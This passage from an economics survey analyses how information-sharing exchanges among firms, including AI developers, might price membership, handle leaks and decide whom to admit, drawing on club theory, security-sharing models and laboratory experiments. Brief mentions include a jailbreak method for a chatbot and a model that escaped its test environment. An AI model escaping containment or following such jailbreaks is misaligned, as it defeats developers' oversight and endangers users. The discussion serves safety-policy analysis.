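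A break-even exchange loses far less value. Suppose its running cost is 9 per potential member. A price of 10 attracts nine firms in ten and so raises 9 per potential member. The firms that stay out value access at less than 10, so the average loss is 0.5 per potential member, out of a total value of 50 per potential member. Schmitz also works out the general break-even case, with a smaller reduction in each buyer's value.

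Such an exchange is possible only because it can exclude firms. Schmitz compares his results with those of Rob (1989) and of Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), who studied goods from which nobody can be excluded. If the cost per person is more than the lowest value a person might place on such a good, the chance that a group pays for it shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This failure disappears when people can be excluded. Schmitz also shows that, with a very large number of buyers, a simple posted price does as well as any more complicated contract. This is little help to an exchange of six firms, because in a small group the most profitable contract makes each firm's access depend on what all the others report. The firms must also sign that contract before anyone builds the exchange.

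*Optimal provision of a public good with costly exclusion*, by Gravel and Poitevin, draws a similar conclusion from a longer list of studies. Excluding people from a non-rival good is wasteful if the person designing the system knows everybody's preferences and means, but it can be part of the best arrangement if people keep that information to themselves. In Gravel and Poitevin's own model, the designer cannot tell rich people from poor ones, and so can charge them different amounts only by offering different services and letting each person choose.

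The welfare effect of small charges remains in dispute. Blomquist and Christensen (2005) argue that welfare at first falls as the price of an excludable public good rises. If so, a token fee could be worse than no fee. *A Comment on The Role of Prices for Excludable Public Goods* (Metcalf and Park 2006) addresses their claim.

### Selling information that the buyer has not seen

All these models assume that buyers know what the good is worth to them, but buyers of information often don't. Kenneth Arrow described the problem in a 1962 essay on invention, and economists now call it the disclosure paradox. Buyers cannot judge a piece of information before they have it, but once they have it, they no longer need to pay for it.

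Suppose a security company offers to sell a developer a method that makes its chatbot give instructions for picking locks. If the company explains the method, the developer can repair the chatbot and decline to buy. If it refuses, the developer cannot tell whether the method is new or works on current models. A partial description may not help, because knowing that the method involves a particular file format may be enough for the developer's engineers to work out the rest. Patents ease this problem for inventors, who can describe an invention publicly and still stop others from using it. Warnings have no such protection, and a law that stopped firms from repairing weaknesses they had heard about would be undesirable.

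A subscription to a stream of reports eases the problem because the buyer does not have to judge each report in advance. A firm can look at last year's warnings, work out how many were useful and decide whether to pay for next year's. The exchange has a reason to maintain quality because disappointed members will not renew. A new firm can judge the exchange from a trial period or a few old reports.

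But a subscription works less well when most of the value comes from rare events. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a warning that saves a member 1,000. Access is then worth 50 a year on average, but there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten years will pass without such a warning, so a well-run exchange can look useless for a decade. Routine reports, such as lists of suspicious internet addresses, may be worth including partly because they show members that the system works. A subscription also does not settle how to persuade members to contribute their own reports.

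### Resale and leaks

An exchange that charges firms different prices has to stop them from reselling reports to one another. In the three-firm example, A pays 50 and C pays 10 for the same reports. C could sell A copies for 30. A would save 20, C would get free access and a profit of 20, and the exchange would lose A's 50, leaving it with 40 towards a cost of 90. A contract can forbid resale, but breaches are hard to detect. If A repairs a weakness that it heard about from C, outsiders cannot tell whether A found the weakness itself.

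Even without resale, leaks reduce what firms will pay. Demsetz's 1964 paper illustrates this with cars. If the law stopped punishing car theft, people would offer less for cars, because they could lose their own and take someone else's. The cars would be as useful as before, but their prices would understate that usefulness and manufacturers would build too few of them.

Suppose each of the three firms has a 40 per cent chance of getting the same information free and in time, from a leak or a friendly engineer. Membership is then worth only 60 to A, 36 to B and 12 to C, a total of 108, which still covers the cost of 90. If the chance of a free copy rises above 50 per cent, the total falls below 90, and no set of charges can pay for the exchange, even if its managers know exactly what membership is worth to each firm.

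Speed gives an exchange some protection, because a leaked copy usually arrives late. If a warning is worth 100 to A when fresh and 40 a month later, A will pay up to 60 to get it fresh, even if it is certain to get it free a month later. An exchange that mainly sends out urgent warnings can therefore charge more than one that mainly keeps a library of lessons from past accidents.

### Ways of charging

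An entry fee is a single payment on joining. It can cover one-time costs, such as checking a new member's security and connecting the firm to the system. It also discourages a firm from joining for a month, copying the archive and leaving, although a minimum membership of two or three years does the same and is easier on a new company with little cash. A yearly charge is a better way than an entry fee to compensate existing members for the added risk of a leak, because that risk lasts as long as the newcomer's membership.

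Flat dues charge every member the same amount each year. *Monopoly Markets in Public Goods* analyses this kind of all-or-nothing price, and says one reason the case is interesting is that the seller needs to know no more about its customers than an ordinary shopkeeper does. Flat dues encourage use because members pay nothing extra to read another report, but firms like C stay out. Dues based on firm size also leave reading free, and they keep more small firms in.

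English lighthouses show that flat charges can bring in more than the service costs without discouraging its use. Trinity House, a charitable society with a royal franchise, collected tolls from ships and spent some of the money on pensions for the families of lost seamen. Some shipowners were paying for new lighthouses they had little use for. Following the economist Ronald Coase, the Clemson notes argue that this was not inefficient, because the tolls did not stop those owners from using any light they wanted. Parliament later ended the pensions, which allowed some reduction in the tolls. On this reasoning, an exchange that collects more than it spends may be unfair to some members, but it is inefficient only if the dues drive firms out.

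An exchange can also draw on other income instead of charging for access, as the shopping plaza does with its car park. A trade association, for instance, could fund an exchange from its general subscriptions. This saves the cost of setting and collecting separate fees, but gives the association less evidence of whether its members value the exchange.

A fee per use should equal the cost that use imposes on others. Schmitz notes that if there is no fixed cost and no crowding, it is efficient to charge each user only the cost of serving that user. For reading a report already in the database, this cost is zero. Suppose each report has a 1-in-50 chance of describing a weakness in a firm's own model, and finding that weakness would be worth 100 to the firm. Opening a report is then worth 2 on average, so a fee of 3 would stop the firm from opening any. The fee would not reduce anyone's costs,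 and the firm would miss the occasional report that mattered. The firm could not pay for only the useful reports, because it has to read a report to find out whether it is useful.

Some uses do impose costs on other members. If a member's question takes four hours of an analyst's time, at a cost of 200, free answers will encourage questions that are worth only 10 to the firms that ask them. A fee of 200 would deter questions worth less than that. The risk of a leak can also justify a fee. Suppose a report has a short description of an attack and a separate file with complete instructions. If each copy of the file adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a leak that would cost the other members 50,000, each download costs them 50 on average. A fee of 50 would discourage firms that need only the description from downloading the file, while the description should stay free.

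Charging firms for the risk of a leak has two weaknesses. Unless the exchange can tell careless firms from careful ones, both pay the same fee, although careless firms cause more of the risk. And for the most dangerous information, nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a leak or the harm it would do, so a rule about who may see the information is easier to defend than a fee.

An exchange can give members a rebate on their dues for sending in useful reports. Suppose a near-miss report takes 4 in staff time to prepare and is worth 40 to the other members together. The firm gains nothing by reporting, so without a rebate it may keep quiet, saving 4 while the others lose 40. A rebate of 5 would make reporting worthwhile. The exchange has to raise its basic dues to fund rebates, and paying one for every report would encourage firms to send trivial ones. Other members could rate each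 report's usefulness, but it is difficult to rate a warning about an accident that never happened. A modest rebate will not persuade a firm to report something it thinks could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

### Ways of rationing

Delay means giving some firms the information later than others. Film companies and publishers use it to charge keener customers more for early access. The Clemson notes describe how a film moves from cinemas to cable channels, rental shops and finally free television, while a book comes out first in hardback and later in paperback. The method is imperfect because a patient film lover can wait and pay very little.

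An exchange could send warnings to paying members at once and to everyone else a month later. The delay would do little harm for lessons from past accidents, which are useful for years, but it would make a warning about an attack in progress almost worthless to the firms that receive it late. Delay would also protect the wrong firms, because a firm may be content to wait when its customers would suffer most of the harm from an accident.

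Delay is better used for vulnerabilities. If a weakness affects one developer's model, the exchange can tell that developer first and the others after the repair. The delay is meant to shorten the time in which a leak could do harm, and the order depends on who can repair the weakness, not on who has paid.

An exchange can serve more firms by also selling a less detailed version at a lower price, and it does not need to know which firm values access most. Suppose the exchange in the three-firm example offers the full reports for 38 and a summary for 14. The summary is worth 50 to A, 30 to B and 15 to C. A buys the full reports because it gains 62 from them and 36 from the summary. B also buys them because it gains 22 from them and 16 from the summary. C buys the summary and gains 1. The payments total 90, and the firms get a total value of 175, compared with 160 if C stays out. The summary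 must be good enough that C buys it but not so good that A or B switches to it.

Whether a second version is worth supplying depends partly on what it costs to produce. Gravel and Poitevin explain that many models assume the supplier pays only for the largest quantity anyone uses, so smaller quantities cost nothing extra. In their own model, each version has to be paid for separately, like separate police forces for separate districts. They find that different versions can still be worthwhile, particularly when incomes differ widely. A safety summary probably falls between these cases, because an analyst has to write it but does not have to investigate the incident again. In the example, the summary is worth producing only if it costs less than the 15 that C gains from it. A summary can also reduce the harm from a leak, since it can list what to test without explaining how to carry out the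 attack.

Limits on use let a firm see information but restrict what it does with it. An exchange may let only a firm's security team read a report, or let the firm use the report to repair its products but not to advertise against the firm that submitted it. Such limits are attractive for non-rival information because they do not reduce the number of firms that can protect themselves, but they are hard to enforce. An exchange can record who opened a file, but it cannot easily tell whether an engineer drew on a competitor's report when designing a new product.

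### What exclusion costs

Exclusion cost is the benefit lost when an exchange keeps out a firm that could have used the information, plus the expense of keeping it out, including applicant checks, secure logins, contracts and enforcement staff. Guarding a harmless lesson from an old accident may cost more than the fees it brings in, in which case publishing it would be cheaper. Demsetz's reasoning about free parking applies here.

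Keeping a firm out of the exchange deprives it of useful information and exposes third parties, such as customers and bystanders, to harm from accidents the firm could have avoided. Suppose a warning would remove a 2 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would cost C 1,000 and other people 9,000. Keeping C out then costs C 20 a year on average and other people 180. The total loss of 200 a year is more than twice the cost of running the whole exchange.

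This seriously weakens the argument that charging shows what a good is worth. C's refusal to pay 45 shows only that access is worth less than 45 to C. Making C legally liable for all the harm would bring the value of access to C closer to its value overall, since access would then be worth 200 to C. But liability does not work fully if the firm could not pay for the harm. If C had only 2,000 to lose, the warning would save it an expected 40 a year, and it would still refuse to pay 45.

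Admitting a firm can also harm third parties. If C's membership added a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a leak that would do 50,000 of harm to the public, the expected loss would be 250 a year, and it would be better to keep C out. C might reasonably receive reports of near misses but not working instructions for an attack.

Members may want to admit an outsider free of charge for their own protection. If an accident at C would cost A and B 1,500 each through lost customers and stricter laws, a 2 per cent annual chance of one gives each of them an expected loss of 30 a year. Both would gain by paying 45 each and letting C join free, as long as C was unlikely to leak. But if the exchange gives free places to firms that would otherwise stay out, firms that could pay will have a reason to threaten to stay out too.

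## Models of rival firms that share security information

Club theory assumes that members do not compete with one another outside the club. A member of a swimming club, for example, loses nothing when another member becomes a better swimmer. Firms in one industry sell to the same customers, so a firm whose warning saves a competitor from an expensive failure may lose sales as a result. Those lost sales reduce the benefit of membership, much as crowding does.

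Such a loss can shrink an exchange. In the earlier example, leaks limited the best size for members to nine firms. If each additional member also cost every existing member 2 in lost business, the best size would fall to seven, and if it cost each of them 4, to five. But economists who have modelled rival firms disagree about how large this loss is, and some conclude that a firm can gain when its competitor learns something useful.

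### Cheaper security and the temptation to withhold

The simplest model leaves out competition for customers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each hold a set of confidential records and decide how much to spend on protecting them. If firm 1 spends x₁ and firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on a portion θ₂ of what it learns, firm 1's chance of a breach depends on x₁ and on θ₂x₂. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimize

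(chance of a breach) × (loss from a breach) + x₁

The key assumption is that a firm's loss from a breach does not depend on whether the other firm suffers one too. If a firm won customers whenever its competitor suffered a breach, it would have an obvious reason to withhold security information. Gordon and colleagues exclude that reason to look for subtler ones.

Suppose a dollar's worth of information from the other firm protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Each firm would spend $100 if it were alone, and each passes on half of what it learns. In equilibrium, each spends $66.70 and receives the equivalent of $33.30 from the other. Both are as secure as they would be alone, at two-thirds of the cost.

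Under other assumptions, sharing changes the level of security as well as its cost. In one example, firm 1's chance of a breach is 1/[(x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1)], where x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' security spending and θ₂ is the share of its information that firm 2 passes on. If a breach would cost 100, a firm that receives no information spends 9 and has a 10 per cent chance of a breach. If both firms share three-quarters of their information, each spends 4 and its chance of a breach falls to 5 per cent. With a different formula, each firm cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. Its total cost still falls, because it saves more on security than it loses through extra breaches. Gordon and colleagues prove that enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost, leaving aside the expense of running the exchange.

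Firms that share information still spend too little on security, because each ignores the protection that its spending gives the others. If the firms in the 1/[(x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1)] example shared everything, each would spend about 3.6, but their combined costs would be lowest if each spent about 4.8.

Each firm is also better off withholding what it knows. The following figures are again for the case where each firm would spend 100 alone. Both firms end up equally secure in every row, so only their spending matters.

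| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass on half | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Only firm 2 passes on half | 50 | 100 |
| Neither passes on anything | 100 | 100 |

Firm 1 gains by withholding its information because firm 2 then has to raise its own security spending to 100, and half the benefit of that spending goes to firm 1. Firm 2 has the same reason to withhold. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when each firm chooses how much to share, both share nothing. But their model has only one round. Firms that expect to deal with each other for years can respond to withholding by withholding in turn, and may therefore share more than the model predicts.

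Gordon and colleagues propose a charge to correct both problems. Whenever firm 2 suffers a breach, firm 1 pays the exchange the full amount of firm 2's loss. Firm 1 also receives a fixed subsidy equal to the loss firm 2 would expect if both firms shared everything and spent the best amounts. In the example with a loss of 100, firm 1 would receive about 2.9 whether or not a breach occurred, and would pay 100 if firm 2 suffered one. Each firm would then bear the full cost of withholding information, and the payments would cancel out on average. The exchange would have to verify every loss and know each firm's chance of a breach. Few firms would join an exchange that could bill them for a competitor's losses.

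### Why closer competitors may share more

Gal-Or and Ghose (2004), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add competition for customers. Surprisingly, firms in their model share more when their products are closer substitutes.

Two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Each firm's sales are

a − b₁ × (own price) + b₂ × (competitor's price) + B

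Here a is the firm's basic level of demand, b₁ measures how many sales a firm loses by raising its price, and b₂ measures how many it gains when its competitor raises its price. If b₂ is zero, the products are unrelated, and as b₂ approaches b₁ they become identical. The term B is the effect of security on customers. It rises with the firm's own investment and with the information it receives, because customers trust a firm more when it learns from others. It falls when the firm's own reports leak.

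Sharing a report therefore does nothing for a firm's own sales at existing prices. It exposes the firm to leaks and makes its competitor more attractive. The firm can still profit, because a competitor with more customers raises its price, and some of those customers then move to the firm that shared. From the conditions that Gal-Or and Ghose derive, sharing a little more pays as long as

b₂ × (sales the competitor gains) > 2b₁ × (sales the firm loses through leaks)

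with both sales figures measured before prices change.

For example, let a be 100, b₁ be 1 and b₂ be 0.5, and ignore security at first. Both firms charge 66.7 and earn 4,444 each. Firm 1 then shares a report, which loses it 1 sale through leaks and brings firm 2 another 5. Firm 2 raises its price to 69.2, which lets firm 1 raise its own to 66.8 and earn 4,462. If b₂ were only 0.2, the same report would lower firm 1's profit from 3,086 to 3,058, because firm 2's higher price would send firm 1 too few customers to make up for the leaks. If b₂ were zero, firm 1 would share nothing.

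Larger firms invest more in security and share more information in this model because they sell more units, so they gain more from a security improvement that lets them charge a slightly higher price. Investment and sharing reinforce each other here, whereas firms in the model of Gordon and colleagues use shared information to cut their security spending.

The surprising result depends on the assumption that shared information makes customers want more of the competitor's product. Gal-Or and Ghose also consider information that lowers the competitor's cost per unit. A competitor with lower costs cuts its price, which hurts the firm that shared, so firms share less than they would without this effect. A warning between AI developers can have either effect. If one developer learns from another how to stop a type of misuse that has been frightening customers, it may attract more of them. If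 it learns a cheaper way to filter dangerous requests, it can answer each query at lower cost and undercut the developer that told it.

The new customers also have to come from somewhere other than the firm that shared. Since b₂ is smaller than b₁, sharing is profitable only if the competitor gains more than twice as many sales as the firm loses. If a safer competitor took customers from the firm one for one, sharing would never be profitable. The result therefore fits industries in which one firm's failure scares customers away from all of them, and in which customers notice when firms cooperate on security. A corporate buyer of security software might notice this cooperation, but someone choosing a chatbot probably would not.

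Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing raises total welfare despite higher prices, because customers value the better security. Firms acting separately share less than an exchange that maximized its members' joint profits would, and that exchange would share less than a planner who also counted the benefit to customers. This ranking assumes that members coordinate only on security. If the two firms in the example also agreed on prices, they would charge 100 instead of 66.7.

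Gal-Or and Ghose also compare firms that decide at the same time with firms that decide one after the other. The firm that commits first shares more because it knows the second will respond by sharing more too, and both earn higher profits. A founding member of an exchange may therefore gain by publicly promising to share before anyone else joins.

### Fees that can end in silence

Neither of these models includes a membership fee, but the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which serves banks and other financial firms, charges fees. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013), a working paper from the University of Texas at San Antonio, examines how different fee policies affect what members report. In its model, each firm divides a fixed security budget between its own technology and the exchange. Information makes the technology more effective but is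 useless without it. Reporting a breach harms the firm's reputation, but less so if its competitor reports one too.

When membership is free and every member receives the same fraction of the pooled information, a firm cares only about the total in the pool. Suppose a large bank wants the pool to hold 0.8 units of information and a small bank wants it to hold 0.5. The large bank supplies all 0.8 and the small bank supplies nothing. If reporting is harmful enough to both, neither supplies anything.

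Liu and colleagues next suppose that the fee and the amount of information received both rise with a firm's assets. Large firms have more to protect, but they also receive more from any given pool of information, so they have less need to add to it. In some circumstances, the firm that would benefit most from reporting does not report.

If an exchange charges firms by how much information they request, they may stop reporting altogether. When the exchange raises its top fee in proportion to the size of the pool, the price of each unit of information stays the same however large the pool grows. A firm's own reports then do not increase the amount it can afford to buy, but they still harm its reputation, so it reports nothing. This result shows that the fee does not reward reporting, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in an exchange that had run out of information, because the calculation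 assumes that the exchange can always supply whatever members order.

All of these policies fail because a member's fee does not depend on what the member reports. The exchange cannot easily base the fee on reports, since it does not know how much each firm has left out. Liu and colleagues therefore propose replacing the fee with an insurance premium equal to the average expected loss of all members. The exchange uses the premiums to compensate members that suffer breaches, in proportion to their losses. A report that prevents breaches at other firms lowers every member's premium, including the reporting firm's. Liu and colleagues conclude that members would then share the amount that is best for the group.

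The proposal is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Suppose a report by one of ten equal members would lower each member's expected loss by 2. Without insurance, the reporting firm gains 2 because its own expected loss falls. If the exchange insures the firm's loss, the firm still gains 2 because its premium falls by that amount. The incentive to report is therefore unchanged for equal members who spend the same on protection as before. Insurance strengthens the incentive for a small bank whose own expected loss would have fallen by only 0.5, because its premium falls by the average reduction across members. It weakens the incentive for a large bank, whose own expected loss would have fallen by more than the average.

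Insurance also gives members less reason to protect themselves. If one of ten members could cut its expected loss by 5 by spending 1, its premium would fall by only 0.5, so it would not spend the money. The paper's equations imply that insured firms generally spend less on protection than would be best for the group, but its proof uses the same symbol for both amounts, treating them as equal. The charge that Gordon and colleagues propose makes a firm bear the other firm's whole loss, whereas the premium in this example makes it bear only a tenth of the total loss.

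A premium based on the average is also a bad deal for small firms, because they help pay for the larger losses of others. Liu and colleagues propose correcting this with a transfer from large members to small ones. In their example, the transfer equals half the difference between a large and a small firm's expected losses without insurance. They also simulate 100 firms over 120 months, but they assume that insured firms share and that sharing reduces breaches, so the simulation cannot test whether insurance would make firms share.

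### Members only, or everyone

A simpler way for an exchange to reward reporting is to give its information only to firms that contribute. Economists have studied this rule mostly in trade associations that pool sales figures. *The Perils of Sharing Information in a Trade Association* studies retailers that all buy from one manufacturer. It describes this "exclusionary" rule as widely used, along with the opposite rule, under which every member sees the pooled figures. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, surveyed 64 associations and found that 24 ran an information exchange. Eight of those gave the results only to firms that took part.

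In Kirby's model, each firm has its own imperfect estimate of how much customers will buy. An association averages the estimates and sends the result only to firms that contributed. Each firm then decides how much to produce, and the total determines the price (Cournot competition).

Pooling raises a firm's expected profit by making its own estimate more accurate, but it also reduces that profit in two ways. Competitors' estimates become more accurate too, and all the firms act on the same estimate, so they expand and contract together and move the price against themselves.

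The gain outweighs the losses only if a firm's cost per unit rises steeply enough as it produces more, because misjudging demand is then expensive. If producing x units costs dx², and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by b, pooling pays when

4d(b + d) > b²(n − 1)(nG + 1)

where n is the number of firms and G, between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of a single firm's estimate. With b = 1 and G = 0.5, two firms gain from pooling if d is above about 0.37. Six firms gain only if it is above 1.8, and twelve only if it is above 3.9. The more competitors receive the same information, the harder it is for the exchange to benefit them. Consumers gain on average in every case.

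Kirby shows that whenever pooling is profitable, no firm does better by leaving, because it would lose the pooled estimate. In earlier models, each firm decided how much to contribute, but all firms received the result. Kirby reports that in one such model, by Xavier Vives in 1984, neither of two firms would contribute, although both could have profited from pooling.

Vives (1990), in *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare*, later compared the two rules in an industry where no single firm can affect the market as a whole. In such an industry, firms have an incentive to contribute only if the results go to contributors alone. A firm that withholds its figures hardly changes the pool, and under open disclosure it still receives the results. The assumption that no firm can affect the whole market fits frontier AI developers badly. If one of six developers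 stops reporting, a large part of the pool disappears, and that developer is worse off too. Under open disclosure, firms in a small group might therefore have more reason to contribute than firms in a large one.

Vives also found that sharing raises the total benefit to firms and customers when firms choose how much to produce but lowers it when they choose prices. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing raises this total even when firms choose prices, but they studied information that improves the product, whereas sales figures only help firms predict demand.

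A members-only rule also works better for sales figures than for safety reports. An association expects figures from every member each month, so it can see who has not sent them. An exchange that receives no safety reports from a member cannot tell whether that member had no incidents or hid them. Members may also send false information, though Kirby assumes they do not. Gordon and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Amir Ziv in which firms understate their costs so that competitors will leave them more of the market. A developer could similarly report trivial incidents to keep its access while withholding serious ones.

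### How many rivals to let in

The rule about who sees the information is separate from the rule about who may join. Under open membership, any firm that accepts the terms may join, while under exclusive membership the existing members decide whom to admit. The difference matters most when a warning lowers the costs of the firms that receive it.

Suppose 12 firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price falls by 1 for every unit sold, and the first unit would sell for 130 more than it costs to make. Each member of an exchange lowers every other member's cost by 1 per unit, for example by passing on ways to prevent faults. There are no leaks or running costs, and reading reports takes no time. These figures, like those in the earlier example, are illustrative.

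| How the 12 firms divide | Profit per firm | Total profit | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 100 | 1,200 | 120 |
| One exchange of 12 | 117.6 | 1,412 | 130.2 |
| One exchange of 9 and one of 3 | 144 for the nine, 36 for the three | 1,404 | 126 |

If membership is open, all 12 firms end up in one exchange. A firm in the group of three could raise its profit from 36 to 142 by joining the larger exchange, and the two left behind would have even more reason to follow. If existing members decide whom to admit, they stop at nine. A tenth member would lower the others' costs by another 1 per unit, but its own costs would fall so much that it would sell far more, pushing the price down by slightly more than 1. The nine members' profits would fall from 144 to 142 each.

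The best size for members is nine here, as in the example with leaks, but this is a coincidence because the reasons differ. If the excluded firms form their own exchange, members of the larger one do best when it contains about (3n + 1)/4 of the industry's n firms. In an industry of six, five firms would shut out the sixth.

Exclusion does more harm here than in a club whose members do not compete. A family that cannot get into a swimming club is no worse off than if the club did not exist, but the three excluded firms earn 36 each, compared with 100 if nobody had formed an exchange, because their competitors' costs have fallen much further than their own. Customers are better off than without any exchange, since more units are sold at a lower price, but they would do better if all the firms belonged to one exchange.

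A tenth firm would gain 106 by joining and cost the nine members about 17 in total, so it could pay them an entry fee that leaves both sides better off. But the profits of the two firms still outside would fall from 36 to about 15 each, and those firms would have no say in the agreement.

The outcome is different when firms exchange information about their costs but cannot use it to lower them. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, studied firms that choose how much to produce and may form an association to share their cost data. When demand is linear, an industry-wide exchange is the only arrangement that no group of firms would want to leave. Whether members want to exclude competitors therefore depends on how the information helps the firm that receives it. Members might share a list of suspicious internet addresses with every firm but resist sharing a technique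 that makes their products cheaper to run.

### Shared danger among AI developers

In the models so far, a firm either loses when its competitor learns something useful or gains because the competitor then raises its price. Firms that face a common danger have another reason to care what competitors know. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI developers whose research could cause a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses.

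Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research means its models surpass human scientists in every field sooner, and it improves the developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, which raises the hazard, or monthly risk of a catastrophe. In the paper's baseline scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if all three developers race.

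Gan asks how much an additional month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a developer accepted it, and calls this reduction the hurdle. A developer that delays alone slows one research programme out of three, so it removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. Its delay also protects the other two developers' businesses, but it does not consider that benefit when deciding. It bears the full cost of the delay, including the worse odds of winning the prize. The following table separates the two causes of haste.

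| | No prize for speed | A prize for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer counts all the hazard | 0.25% a month | 2.75% a month |
| Developer counts a third of the hazard | 0.75% a month | 8.3% a month |

If a common rule slows everyone equally, no developer can gain a lead and the full hazard counts, so a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month justifies a delay. A developer racing two others needs a reduction of 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times as much. Undercounting the hazard triples the required reduction with or without a prize, so it raises the requirement by far more when there is a prize. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6 per cent.

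Gan calls these figures illustrative. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research and set the strength of competition for the prize to match, so the 8.3 per cent follows from that assumption and is not a measurement of real companies. The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is, and the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. In that case undercounting explains more of the added risk than competition for the prize does, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, but it explains less if the chance is 75 per cent. If a full-speed race would take less than about 13 months, no strength of competition leads developers to spend half their computing power on research.

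Gan does consider one kind of shared information, capability findings. If every developer published these at once, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move all developers forward together. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would fall short of this, because developers would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors would read what they published.

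He distinguishes this from publishing safety findings, which he does not model. In his equations, developers build up safety knowledge through research over time but cannot warn one another of near misses. He also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety and leaves out the choice of what to report, so the model cannot show whether developers would share warnings or how many firms an exchange should admit.

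He calculates the effect of making safety research 25 per cent more productive for every developer, which is roughly what an effective exchange of warnings might do. If the developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond by racing faster, raising research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent and about a quarter of the gain is lost.

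Shared losses also give a developer a reason to warn its competitors free of charge. This reason is strongest for warnings that make a competitor safer without making it faster, such as an account of how a model escaped its test environment. It is weaker for a method of controlling models that would let a competitor safely skip months of testing, because the competitor could then win the prize.

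## Laboratory experiments on groups that can shut people out

In several models of rival firms, members of an exchange withhold what they know unless they lose something by doing so. Shutting out anyone who does not contribute is one way to create that loss. Economists have tried this in the laboratory by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play a simplified version of the problem.

In the standard version, known as a public goods game, each member of a group receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a group account. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and every token in the group account pays half a token to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each person earns 40. If one person keeps all her tokens while the other three contribute theirs, she earns 50 and they earn 30 each. Each person always earns more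 by keeping a token, but if everybody keeps everything, they earn only 20 each. People usually contribute a moderate amount at first and less in later rounds.

### Who may enter and leave

Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation*, let subjects move between groups under three rules. Under the first, anyone could enter or leave. Under the second, newcomers needed the group's consent to enter, but members could leave freely. Under the third, anyone could enter, but members needed consent to leave. The rule significantly affected how individuals behaved and how well groups did, but no rule worked very well. According to a later paper by Gary Charness and Chun-Lei Yang, average earnings even under the best conditions were 42.5 per cent of the highest possible.

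*Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009), the successor to that experiment, used a good that became crowded, so groups had a best size, as in Buchanan's theory. Groups came closest to that size when entry was restricted. Members who controlled admission contributed more than members of equally large groups that anyone could enter, and they lost less to crowding. This is probably because, when entry is free, a group that contributes generously attracts newcomers until crowding cancels its advantage. Restricted entry raised average earnings for only some of the subjects.

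### Whether the threat of exclusion raises contributions

Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, gave groups more ways to change their membership. They recruited 171 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and put 117 of them into societies of nine, each of which began as three groups of three. Everyone received 25 tokens in each period. After every three periods, subjects saw the average contribution of each member of their own group and the average for each of the other groups. Anyone could then leave their group. The remaining members could expel someone by majority vote, and two groups could merge if at least 60 per cent of the members on each side agreed. After 15 periods, the subjects received new identification numbers and played another 15.

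In one version, with 63 subjects, a contributed token produced more in larger groups, from a total of 1.455 in a group of three to 2.577 in a group of nine. In a second version, with 54 subjects, the total rose only until a group had four members, when it reached 1.6. The remaining 54 subjects played in fixed groups of three, six or nine, which no one could leave or be expelled from.

| Groups | Share of tokens contributed, leaving out the last three periods of each run |
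|---|---|
| Fixed, three members | 52% |
| Fixed, six members | 37% |
| Fixed, nine members | 22% |
| Changeable, returns rising up to nine members | 91% |
| Changeable, returns rising up to four members | 84% |

The payoffs help to explain why the threat of expulsion worked. In a group of nine who all contribute everything, each earns about 64 a period. A member who keeps her tokens earns about 82, so she gains about 54 over the three periods before the next vote. If the others then expel her and she plays alone, she earns 25 a period, which is about 118 less over the next three periods than if she had stayed. In a group of four in the second version, she would gain 45 by keeping her tokens and lose 45 if expelled, so the threat is much weaker. Likewise, the threat of expulsion from an exchange is weak if its members benefit little from belonging.

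After the last vote, the groups kept the same members, but nobody could be expelled. In the second run, the share of subjects who contributed nothing rose from 20 per cent in the first of the three remaining periods to 27 per cent in the next and 46 per cent in the last. If voting had worked only by bringing generous people together, those people would probably have kept contributing.

The comparison with fixed groups still doesn't isolate the effect of expulsion, because members of the changeable groups could also leave, merge and see what each person had given. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, distinguish two ways voluntary membership might help. Cooperative people can choose one another as partners, and they can threaten to leave if others free ride. Nosenzo and Tufano found that voluntary participation had a positive effect even in a game played only once.

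Expelled subjects could join another group or return to their old one. By Charness and Yang's definition, 39 of the 117 people in changeable groups began as low contributors and later gave nearly everything. They contrast this with an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, published in 2005, in which expulsion was permanent. The people who remained contributed a lot, but the group expelled more and more members and the total benefit fell. In an industry with few firms, this is a reason to suspend a member that reports nothing instead of expelling it permanently.

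### Whether groups stay too small

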